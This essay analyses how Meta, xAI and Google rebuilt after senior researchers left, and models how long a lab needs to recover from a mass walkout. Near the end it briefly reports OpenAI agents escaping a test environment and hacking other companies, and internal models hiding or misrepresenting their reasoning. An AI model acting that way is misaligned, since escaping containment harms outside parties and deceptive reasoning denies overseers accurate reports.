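The standard Muse Wonder did worse, scoring 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 21 points higher. Muse Wonder was already 14 points behind Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Muse Wonder also cost more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at $6.95 per task in the index compared with $1.27, and scored lower than Sol's 55.

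Meta's own research suggests one reason for the drop. The company compared its models on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted, which Meta attributes to Muse Wonder Full's larger base model (the model produced by pretraining). Perhaps a rebuilt team can raise scores on familiar tests fairly quickly through post-training but needs a bigger pretraining run to improve broader ability. If so, Meta's September score made it look closer to the leaders than it was.

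### xAI's eleven co-founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, including Jimmy Ba, who co-wrote one of the most cited papers in AI, and the former DeepMind engineer Igor Babuschkin. All eleven had reportedly left by 28 March 2026.

The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) dates the main events:

- **February 2025.** Christian Szegedy left.
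- **2 February 2026.** SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI.
- **10 February.** Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure. Ba resigned within a day, reportedly amid tension over demands for better models.
- **13 March.** Musk said xAI's coding tools couldn't compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said the company was "not built right the first time around" and was being rebuilt.
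- **Late March.** Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, told people he was leaving. Ross Nordeen, the last co-founder, left on 27 March.

The article predicted that no amount of money could rebuild a research culture once the people who created it had left. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, at first seemed to disprove this when it released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model scored 54, six points behind the leader.

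xAI has not said when it began training Grok 4.5, so it is unclear how much of the work predates the departures. The model's accuracy on a test of factual knowledge was 52%, up from 35% for Grok 4.3, which xAI had released in the spring. The rate at which it made up answers also rose, from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that larger models tend to recall more facts and answer more confidently, and that this held for Grok. The improvement in accuracy suggests that xAI had trained a larger base model.

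If pretraining took three months and post-training another month, xAI would have started pretraining in early March, while Kroiss was still in charge of it. Even if pretraining began in April, it would have used designs, data and software that his team had prepared. Most of the base model therefore probably came from the people who had left.

The coding skills are more likely to be new. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 with the coding start-up Cursor. Peers' *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* reported that the two companies introduced the model jointly. SpaceX had announced its deal with Cursor in April, so much of the joint work probably took place after the last co-founder left. Coding was also the weakness Musk had admitted in March. xAI seems to have filled its largest gap by using Cursor's team before the purchase closed.

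xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 61, five points above Grok 4.5, 23 above Grok 4.3 and two behind the leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about five weeks earlier, had the same score. Four and a half months after losing its last co-founder, xAI was closer to the leading model than it had been in the spring.

Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described how xAI and Meta had caught up, and quoted Musk's prediction that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models". Grok 4.7 was a modest improvement. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* gives it a score of 35, compared with 31 for Grok 4.6, almost certainly on the new version of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on that version at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

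On 10 November, Musk acknowledged that xAI was behind, calling the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. His forecast for Grok 4.7 is a reason to be cautious about this one.

### Google's senior departures

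Google lost fewer people, but some were very senior. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left in June 2026, two of Jumper's colleagues left soon afterwards, and Jeff Dean's group of four left in August. Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to The Week's *Google* (2026).

These exits would have affected Gemini very differently. Losing Jumper probably harmed DeepMind's science more than its language models, whereas Shazeer had helped lead Gemini. Hassabis stayed within Alphabet, where his former colleagues could still consult him.

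Google had begun to fall behind before anyone left in June. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in April, but OpenAI and Anthropic then released stronger models. By mid-July, according to scores published that month, six labs had a model that scored above 50 (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Z.ai), and Google was apparently not one of them.

Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, appeared on 30 September. It was the company's first proprietary model outside its smaller, faster Flash range in more than seven months. Shazeer and Jumper left about four months into that gap, so their departures can't explain most of it, though they may have lengthened it.

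Argon scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Only selected users could try it at first, and paying subscribers got access in mid-October.

Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on 28 October, with 59 points to Opus 5.5's 58. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted a large improvement in coding, where Google had been weak. But Google also limited Carbon to selected users at first. According to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), its rate of made-up answers was 11%, against 4% for Argon, and developers found it two to four times slower.

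Google kept the lead only until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, came third with a score of 61, four points behind Fable 5.2.

According to Decrypt, Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu later said that AI itself had also helped. Neither explanation requires Google to have replaced Shazeer or Dean. Google must have done most of Argon's training before Dean left, which was less than two months before the model's release.

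Google's experience is therefore stronger evidence of how well a large lab can finish existing projects without a few of its leaders than of how fast it can replace those leaders. Gemini 4's successors will be a better test of replacement, since Google will have to design them without Shazeer and Dean.

### The three labs side by side

The table compares the labs by time and by distance from the leader, calculated from the Artificial Analysis scores. Each old model's distance is measured from the top models available when its replacement arrived.

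| | Meta | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New division, June 2025 | Last co-founder leaves, March 2026 | Jeff Dean leaves, August 2026 |
| Time to next competitive model | 10 months (Muse Spark) | 3.5 months (Grok 4.5) | Under 2 months (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Gap with the old model | About 39 points (Llama 4 Maverick) | About 25 points (Grok 4.3) | At least 12 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
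| Smallest gap since | 2 points (Muse Wonder Full, October) | 2 points (Grok 4.6, August) | 1 point ahead (Gemini 4 Carbon, October) |
| Gap in November 2026 | 21 points (Muse Wonder) | 30 points (Grok 4.7) | 4 points (Gemini 4 Neon) |

These rebuilding times depend heavily on when the count starts. xAI's rises from three and a half months to nearly five if the count starts with Tony Wu's exit in February. Google's rises to between three and four months if it starts with the June departures. Meta's falls to nine months if it starts when Wang says the rebuild began.

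The gaps for the old models are rough estimates. Llama 4 Maverick was a year old when Muse Spark replaced it, and Maverick's score comes from an earlier round of testing. Grok 4.3 came out after xAI's last co-founder left, though xAI must have done much of the work on it before then. Google's figure compares a small, fast model with GPT-6 Astra, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was too old for a fair comparison.

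The November gaps exaggerate how far Meta and xAI slipped. Muse Wonder Full went from two points behind Opus 5.5 to at least eight points behind when the tests changed, and the release of Fable 5.2 widened every other lab's gap to the leader. Meta's figure is also for its standard model. But Google stayed within four points of the leader despite the same new tests and the release of Fable 5.2.

The three labs look much closer when measured by the age of the models they matched. Meta was about eight weeks behind OpenAI in early September, and xAI was about five weeks behind in August. Google matched GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of its release and was the only one of the three to reach first place.

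### Other explanations for the recoveries

Catching up was unusually easy in the summer of 2026. Only two labs had a model that scored above 50 in early June, but six did by mid-July. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 that month, ahead of both Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1, although Moonshot had not bought a famous team and had spent far less than Meta. When so many labs reach a similar level at once, much of the progress probably comes from methods that most of them know rather than from how well any one of them replaced its staff.

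Part of Meta's improvement came from a known method. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, a type that OpenAI had introduced in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained one, and some of Meta's recruits had worked on such models at OpenAI. A lab that wanted to move ahead of its rivals would get less help from published work.

All three companies also kept very large amounts of computing power when researchers left. Meta planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, and Google about $205 billion. xAI kept its Colossus supercomputer, which has more than 200,000 Nvidia chips. A lab with this much capacity can run more experiments in parallel, so it can try ideas that an experienced researcher would have ruled out. But even Google's funds are limited. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on such investment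 in the third quarter alone, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

The people who stayed probably mattered even more. Eight senior people are known to have left Google between June and August, while its research and engineering staff was still growing. Those who remained already knew Google's systems, an advantage a lab would lose if its ordinary researchers left along with its leaders.

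xAI's eleven co-founders were a heavier loss for a younger company. If all of them were among the 150 people David Luan would trust with a giant computing budget, xAI lost about 7% of the world's supply and still came within two points of the leader. That might mean such people are easier to do without than Luan thought. But xAI still had their designs and the staff they had trained, and it had help from Cursor, so its summer models are weak evidence against him.

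The damage from losing researchers is hard to see at first because the lab can still finish work they began. If a lab takes eight months to develop a model and its lead researchers leave after five, the model would still appear three months later without any replacements, and outsiders might conclude that the lab had recovered. The departures would show in the next model, because somebody else had to choose its design.

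xAI's record fits this pattern. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 did well in July and August, and Grok 4.7 then failed to keep up with the leaders. But the pattern could have other causes. The rivals all released strong models in the autumn, the new tests may have suited Grok badly, and xAI was busy absorbing Cursor. Grok 5 should be more informative, because xAI will have had time to plan it after the co-founders left.

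How quickly a lab rebuilds also depends on who wanted the change. Meta decided to rebuild after Llama 4 failed, so it could choose its new leaders first and keep whichever existing staff it needed. It also planned to discard much of the old system, so knowledge of that system mattered less. Dean's group left Google on good terms, and Alphabet invested in their company, so former colleagues could presumably still ask them questions. If researchers resign in protest, their lab would still want to use their methods but might get little help from them.

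At xAI, it is hard to tell resignations from forced departures. The Next Web says all eleven co-founders chose to leave, but Ba reportedly left under pressure to improve the models, and Musk was already planning a rebuild. If Musk wanted some of them to leave, he may have had time to prepare that an employer surprised by resignations would not.

None of the three labs lost most of its researchers in a single week. At xAI, Wu and Ba left within a day of each other, but Nordeen left thirteen months after Szegedy. Kroiss, who led the pretraining team, was one of the last two co-founders to leave and stayed for several weeks after Wu and Ba did.

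## What changes when many researchers leave at once?

In November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign, the closest any frontier lab has come to losing most of its staff in a single week. The board gave in the next day. The crisis shows how powerful a threat to leave can be, but because the employees stayed, there is no evidence from it of how long a lab would take to recover if its researchers left. The best available estimate of recovery time comes from a simple calculation based on the evidence about hiring, start delays and ramp-up.

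### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit within hours, as did its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers. GeekWire has reconstructed the days that followed from court records in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft.

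By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to employ anyone who left OpenAI, with the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, or more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees, enough to match their pay and replace their unvested shares. On Sunday night, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

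OpenAI's employees published their letter on Monday, saying that they "may choose to resign" and that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported that to keep them, the directors would have to resign, appoint two new independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. By the end of the day, 747 employees had signed and the board was still refusing their demands, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

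Microsoft's offer was a major reason the employees' threats worked. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The staff were also nearly unanimous, and their main demand was easy to meet, since the board only had to reverse a decision it had made a few days earlier. A lab whose researchers wanted it to stop training its next model would lose far more by agreeing, so its executives might prefer to try to replace the researchers.

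Probably not all 747 would have left. A former employee told Business Insider that joining Microsoft was a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. Staff saw Microsoft as bureaucratic. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) explains that they also stood to lose money, because a recent valuation of $86 billion would have let them sell some of their shares. But the board could not know how many people were bluffing, and losing even half of them would have crippled the company.

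### A simple model of recovery

Suppose a lab loses L researchers at once. It signs h new ones a month, not counting those it needs to cover ordinary turnover. Each recruit starts d months after signing and takes another r months to become fully productive. The last replacement signs after L/h months, so the time to full recovery is

T = d + L/h + r

Suppose 400 of a hypothetical lab's 1,000 researchers resign in the same week. If the lab signs 40 replacements a month, signing all 400 takes ten months. With a start delay of two months and a ramp-up time of six, the last replacement starts in month 12, which returns headcount to normal, and reaches full output in month 18.

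Halving the ramp-up time would cut the total to 15 months, and doubling the hiring rate would cut it to 13. Faster hiring helps more when the lab takes longer to sign all its replacements than to train one of them. In this example, that happens when more than 240 people leave.

Once hiring reaches its full pace, 240 newcomers are in their first six months. If each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time (the burden behind Brooks's law), training them occupies the equivalent of 48 of the 600 researchers who stayed.

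The table repeats the calculation for a loss of 50 and a loss of 800, with the same rates of hiring and training.

| | 50 leave | 400 leave | 800 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sign all the replacements | 1.25 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Time to full recovery | 9.25 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| Most newcomers in training at once | 50 | 240 | 240 |
| Share of remaining researchers' time spent training them | 1% | 8% | 24% |
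| Work lost, in months of the whole lab's normal output | 0.3 | 4.5 | 13 |

The last row is based on the assumption that newcomers' output rises evenly over their first six months. When 400 people leave, each post is empty for seven months on average, and the newcomer's slow start loses the equivalent of another three months of work. The total loss is 4,000 researcher-months, plus 480 that colleagues spend on training.

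The damage grows faster than the number of leavers because the lab can sign only a limited number of replacements each month. If the same 400 people had left at 40 a month, the lab could have signed a replacement for each one on the day they left, and it would have lost about 2,500 researcher-months instead of 4,500. This delay in hiring is a large part of why a mass departure is worse than the same number of resignations spread over a year.

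### Where the formula breaks down

When only 50 people leave, the lab can sign replacements within about five weeks, so the recovery time depends almost entirely on how long they take to start and then become fully productive. The formula may overstate the harm, since a lab of 1,000 can move people between teams. But it could badly understate the harm if the 50 include most of the people who run pretraining.

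If 800 researchers left, the remaining 200 would have to interview enough candidates to fill 40 posts a month while training 240 newcomers. If one in five of those 200 knew the lab's systems well enough to teach, those 40 would have to do the work of 48 teachers, leaving them no time for research, and the lab would have to slow its hiring.

For large losses, it is better to assume that hiring depends on how many researchers the lab has left. At full strength, the imagined lab's 40 hires a month equal 4% of its staff. If it can grow by at most 4% a month, signing replacements for 400 people takes 13 months (ln(1,000/600) / ln(1.04)) instead of ten, and signing 800 takes 41 months instead of 20. Full recovery then takes 21 months after a loss of 400 and 49 after a loss of 800. These estimates are still optimistic because they assume recruits can interview other candidates as soon as they sign.

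There may also be too few candidates. By the rough estimate given earlier, a lab that needed 800 specialists in language and multimodal models would have to recruit at least a fifth of all such specialists at the ten companies Zeki Data tracks.

OpenAI would have been an extreme case if 747 of its 770 employees had left in 2023. At that year's growth rate of about 33 people a month, replacing them would have taken nearly 23 months, and only 23 employees would have remained to choose and train the new hires. This would have been closer to founding a new company than to rebuilding an old one, although OpenAI would still have had GPT-4.

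The formula also measures time from when the lab is ready to sign its first recruits. A lab that recruits all year has candidates waiting, but one starting its searches from scratch would probably need about six more weeks, judging by how long specialist AI job adverts stay open.

### Using real figures

No lab has published its values for h, d and r, but the evidence on hiring and ramp-up gives rough limits. The table applies these limits to a lab that loses 400 of its 1,000 researchers.

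| | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net hires a month | 60 | 26 | Fast: 600 researchers growing at Anthropic's 152% a year. Slow: six a week, the low estimate for OpenAI |
| Start delay | 0.5 months | 12 months | Fast: customary American notice. Slow: a year of garden leave |
| Ramp-up time | 3 months | 12 months | Range for experienced recruits |
| **Time to full recovery** | **10 months** | **39 months** | |

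Both the fast and slow cases are unlikely. The fast case uses the growth rate of the lab that researchers currently most want to join, and a lab that had just lost 40% of its researchers would be less attractive. In the slow case, the lab waits a year for its last recruits, but it could choose people who can start sooner. If it hired mainly in California and cut the start delay to two months, the total for the slow case would fall to 29 months.

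### Competition for the people who stayed and the people who left

Rivals try to recruit from a lab in trouble. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was already pursuing OpenAI's staff on the day they published their letter. According to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*, he offered to match the full pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and a senior scientist at Nvidia also advertised openings. In the model, if rivals hired away ten more of the remaining researchers each month, net hiring would drop from 40 a month to 30, and full recovery would take 21 months instead of 18.

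Departing researchers may also stay together and compete with their old employer. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic, and Fortune (2023) suggested during the crisis that some of OpenAI's best staff might do the same. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to prevent Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or xAI.

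At the time, industry analysts Patel and Nishball (2023) estimated in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* that starting a new company would set the departing team back more than a year, because they would have to rebuild GPT-4 and would struggle to get enough chips. Microsoft had the chips and the legal right to use GPT-4. The analysts expected the team to continue there almost without a break if Microsoft could also give them OpenAI's training data and code, and to be delayed four to six months if it couldn't.

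These were quick guesses, made three days after the firing by people who thought the move to Microsoft had already happened. Training a frontier model has also become much more expensive since then. A team that moved to a rival today would have its new employer's chips, data and code but could not legally take its old employer's, so the estimated delay of four to six months is probably the closest comparison. If that estimate still held, the researchers who left in the invented example would be back at full speed about a year before their old lab.

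Their old lab would also have to pay more. If it offered each of the 400 replacements $1 million a year more than it paid the person who left, that would cost $400 million a year. The 600 who stayed would be harder to replace and would have rival offers to compare. Giving them the same raise would cost another $600 million a year, more than the extra pay for the new recruits.

### Would replacements have the same objections?

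OpenAI's employees clearly objected to their board in 2023, but outsiders had no particular reason to share that grievance, and Microsoft, Salesforce and Nvidia wanted to hire the staff. If researchers leave because they think their lab is building something dangerous, some of the people the lab tries to hire will agree with them.

In the model, if one candidate in ten refuses on principle and the lab can't find substitutes, it signs 36 people a month instead of 40 and takes 19 months instead of 18 to recover from losing 400 researchers. If half refuse, recovery takes 28 months, as long as replacing 800 people takes when every candidate is willing.

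Worries about safety are common at all the leading labs. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

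*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the first day, with 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Not all of them were safety specialists; at least five from OpenAI had pretraining in their job titles, including the lead for pretraining systems. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in protest that September, had also signed.

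*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces figures showing that the signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn. OpenAI's total of 10,473 looks too high, because the company planned to employ only 8,000 people by December, so the true share there was probably above 4%. The share was presumably higher among senior researchers, since thezvi noted that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

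But the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for a slowdown now, so signing was far from refusing to work at a frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. In the signatories' comments, one OpenAI pretraining researcher feared every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. An Anthropic employee wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and another OpenAI employee didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going. These three signatories would probably react very differently to a job offer from a lab whose staff had just walked out.

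In the autumn, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining for one model to improve security.

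This is better evidence of a shared objection than the July statement, because it concerns models that already exist and some of the people want training to stop. But Mills doesn't estimate how many employees feel this way, and fear alone had evidently not made most of them resign. Candidates from outside the field would also find it hard to judge a warning about a model they had never seen. Researchers at a rival lab with similar models could judge it much better, and they are the candidates a lab would most want.

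### Why many people might still take the jobs

Many capable researchers think the dangers are overstated or too uncertain to justify slowing down. The think tank IFP examined the claims behind the July statement and found the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. It also warned that a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. A researcher who gives more weight to those benefits might think leaving was a mistake.

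The vacancies would also be unusually attractive. A mass departure opens senior posts that might otherwise have stayed filled for years, and they come with control over large amounts of computing power. A researcher stuck in the middle ranks of a rival could become head of a team. The hiring lab would probably also offer more money.

Others might join because they share the leavers' worries. The July signatories worked at the companies whose race many of them feared, and several described their jobs as a way to make AI safer. A Google employee wrote that they had devoted their career to the safety of highly capable AI, and an Anthropic employee wanted to "make safety part of the race". Someone with these motives could decide that a lab needed them more after losing its most cautious researchers, or could just as easily decide that they would have no allies there.

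A worried candidate may also believe that refusing would achieve nothing, because someone else would take the post. Companies reason similarly when they decline to slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. A dispute over military work shows why this reasoning might be right. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were then reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had rejected, although nearly 1,000 of their employees had signed a letter urging them to resist, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

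The reason for a walkout probably affects hiring more than how many people are generally worried about AI. If 400 researchers left over a broad disagreement about the pace of progress, the lab could look for candidates who disagreed with them. Replacing them would be harder if they left over a specific incident that other experts could check. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as Axios reported. After that statement, a recruiter would struggle to persuade candidates that researchers who left over the breach had overreacted.

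A lab can also try to win back the people who left by meeting some of their demands. They already know its systems, so they need almost no ramp-up, and they may not have started work elsewhere. Altman, Brockman and Pachocki were back at OpenAI within days of leaving in 2023, which restored the company faster than any amount of outside hiring could have.

### How automation changes the number to replace

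In the model so far, the lab must replace every person who leaves. If AI agents and the remaining staff can take over some of the work, a smaller number can replace L. With the original rates, a lab that lost 400 people but needed to replace only 200 would recover in 13 months instead of 18, and one that needed to replace 100 would recover in ten and a half. Even a single essential replacement would take eight months, because that person still has to start work and learn the lab's systems.

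The number depends on what the departing researchers did. IFP divides the automation of AI research into software engineering and research taste. Models are further ahead in engineering, where the length of the tasks they can handle has doubled about every seven months. One July signatory from Anthropic said they no longer write any code and instead give Claude high-level instructions, which it turns into experiments. If this person resigned, the lab could still produce code as fast as before, but somebody else would have to decide what Claude should work on.

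Evidence on AI models' research taste is mixed. IFP cites an Anthropic study in which the company's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Epoch AI's tests from October and November 2026 were less encouraging. A lab could probably rely on its models for problems with a clear score, like the one in Anthropic's study, before it could rely on them to choose the design of its next large model.

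After a walkout, the lab could run more agents with some of the computing power freed from the leavers' unfinished experiments, but fewer people would be left to check the agents' work. That would be particularly awkward if the walkout were over safety, because researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

The vacancies that remain after automation are also harder to fill. Suppose that models and colleagues could do the work of all but 40 of the 400 researchers who left, and that those 40 had decided how to use the lab's computing power. At 40 hires a month, the lab would recover in nine months. But such people are scarce, and if the lab could hire only two a month, recovery would take 28 months, ten months longer than it took to replace all 400 in the original example.
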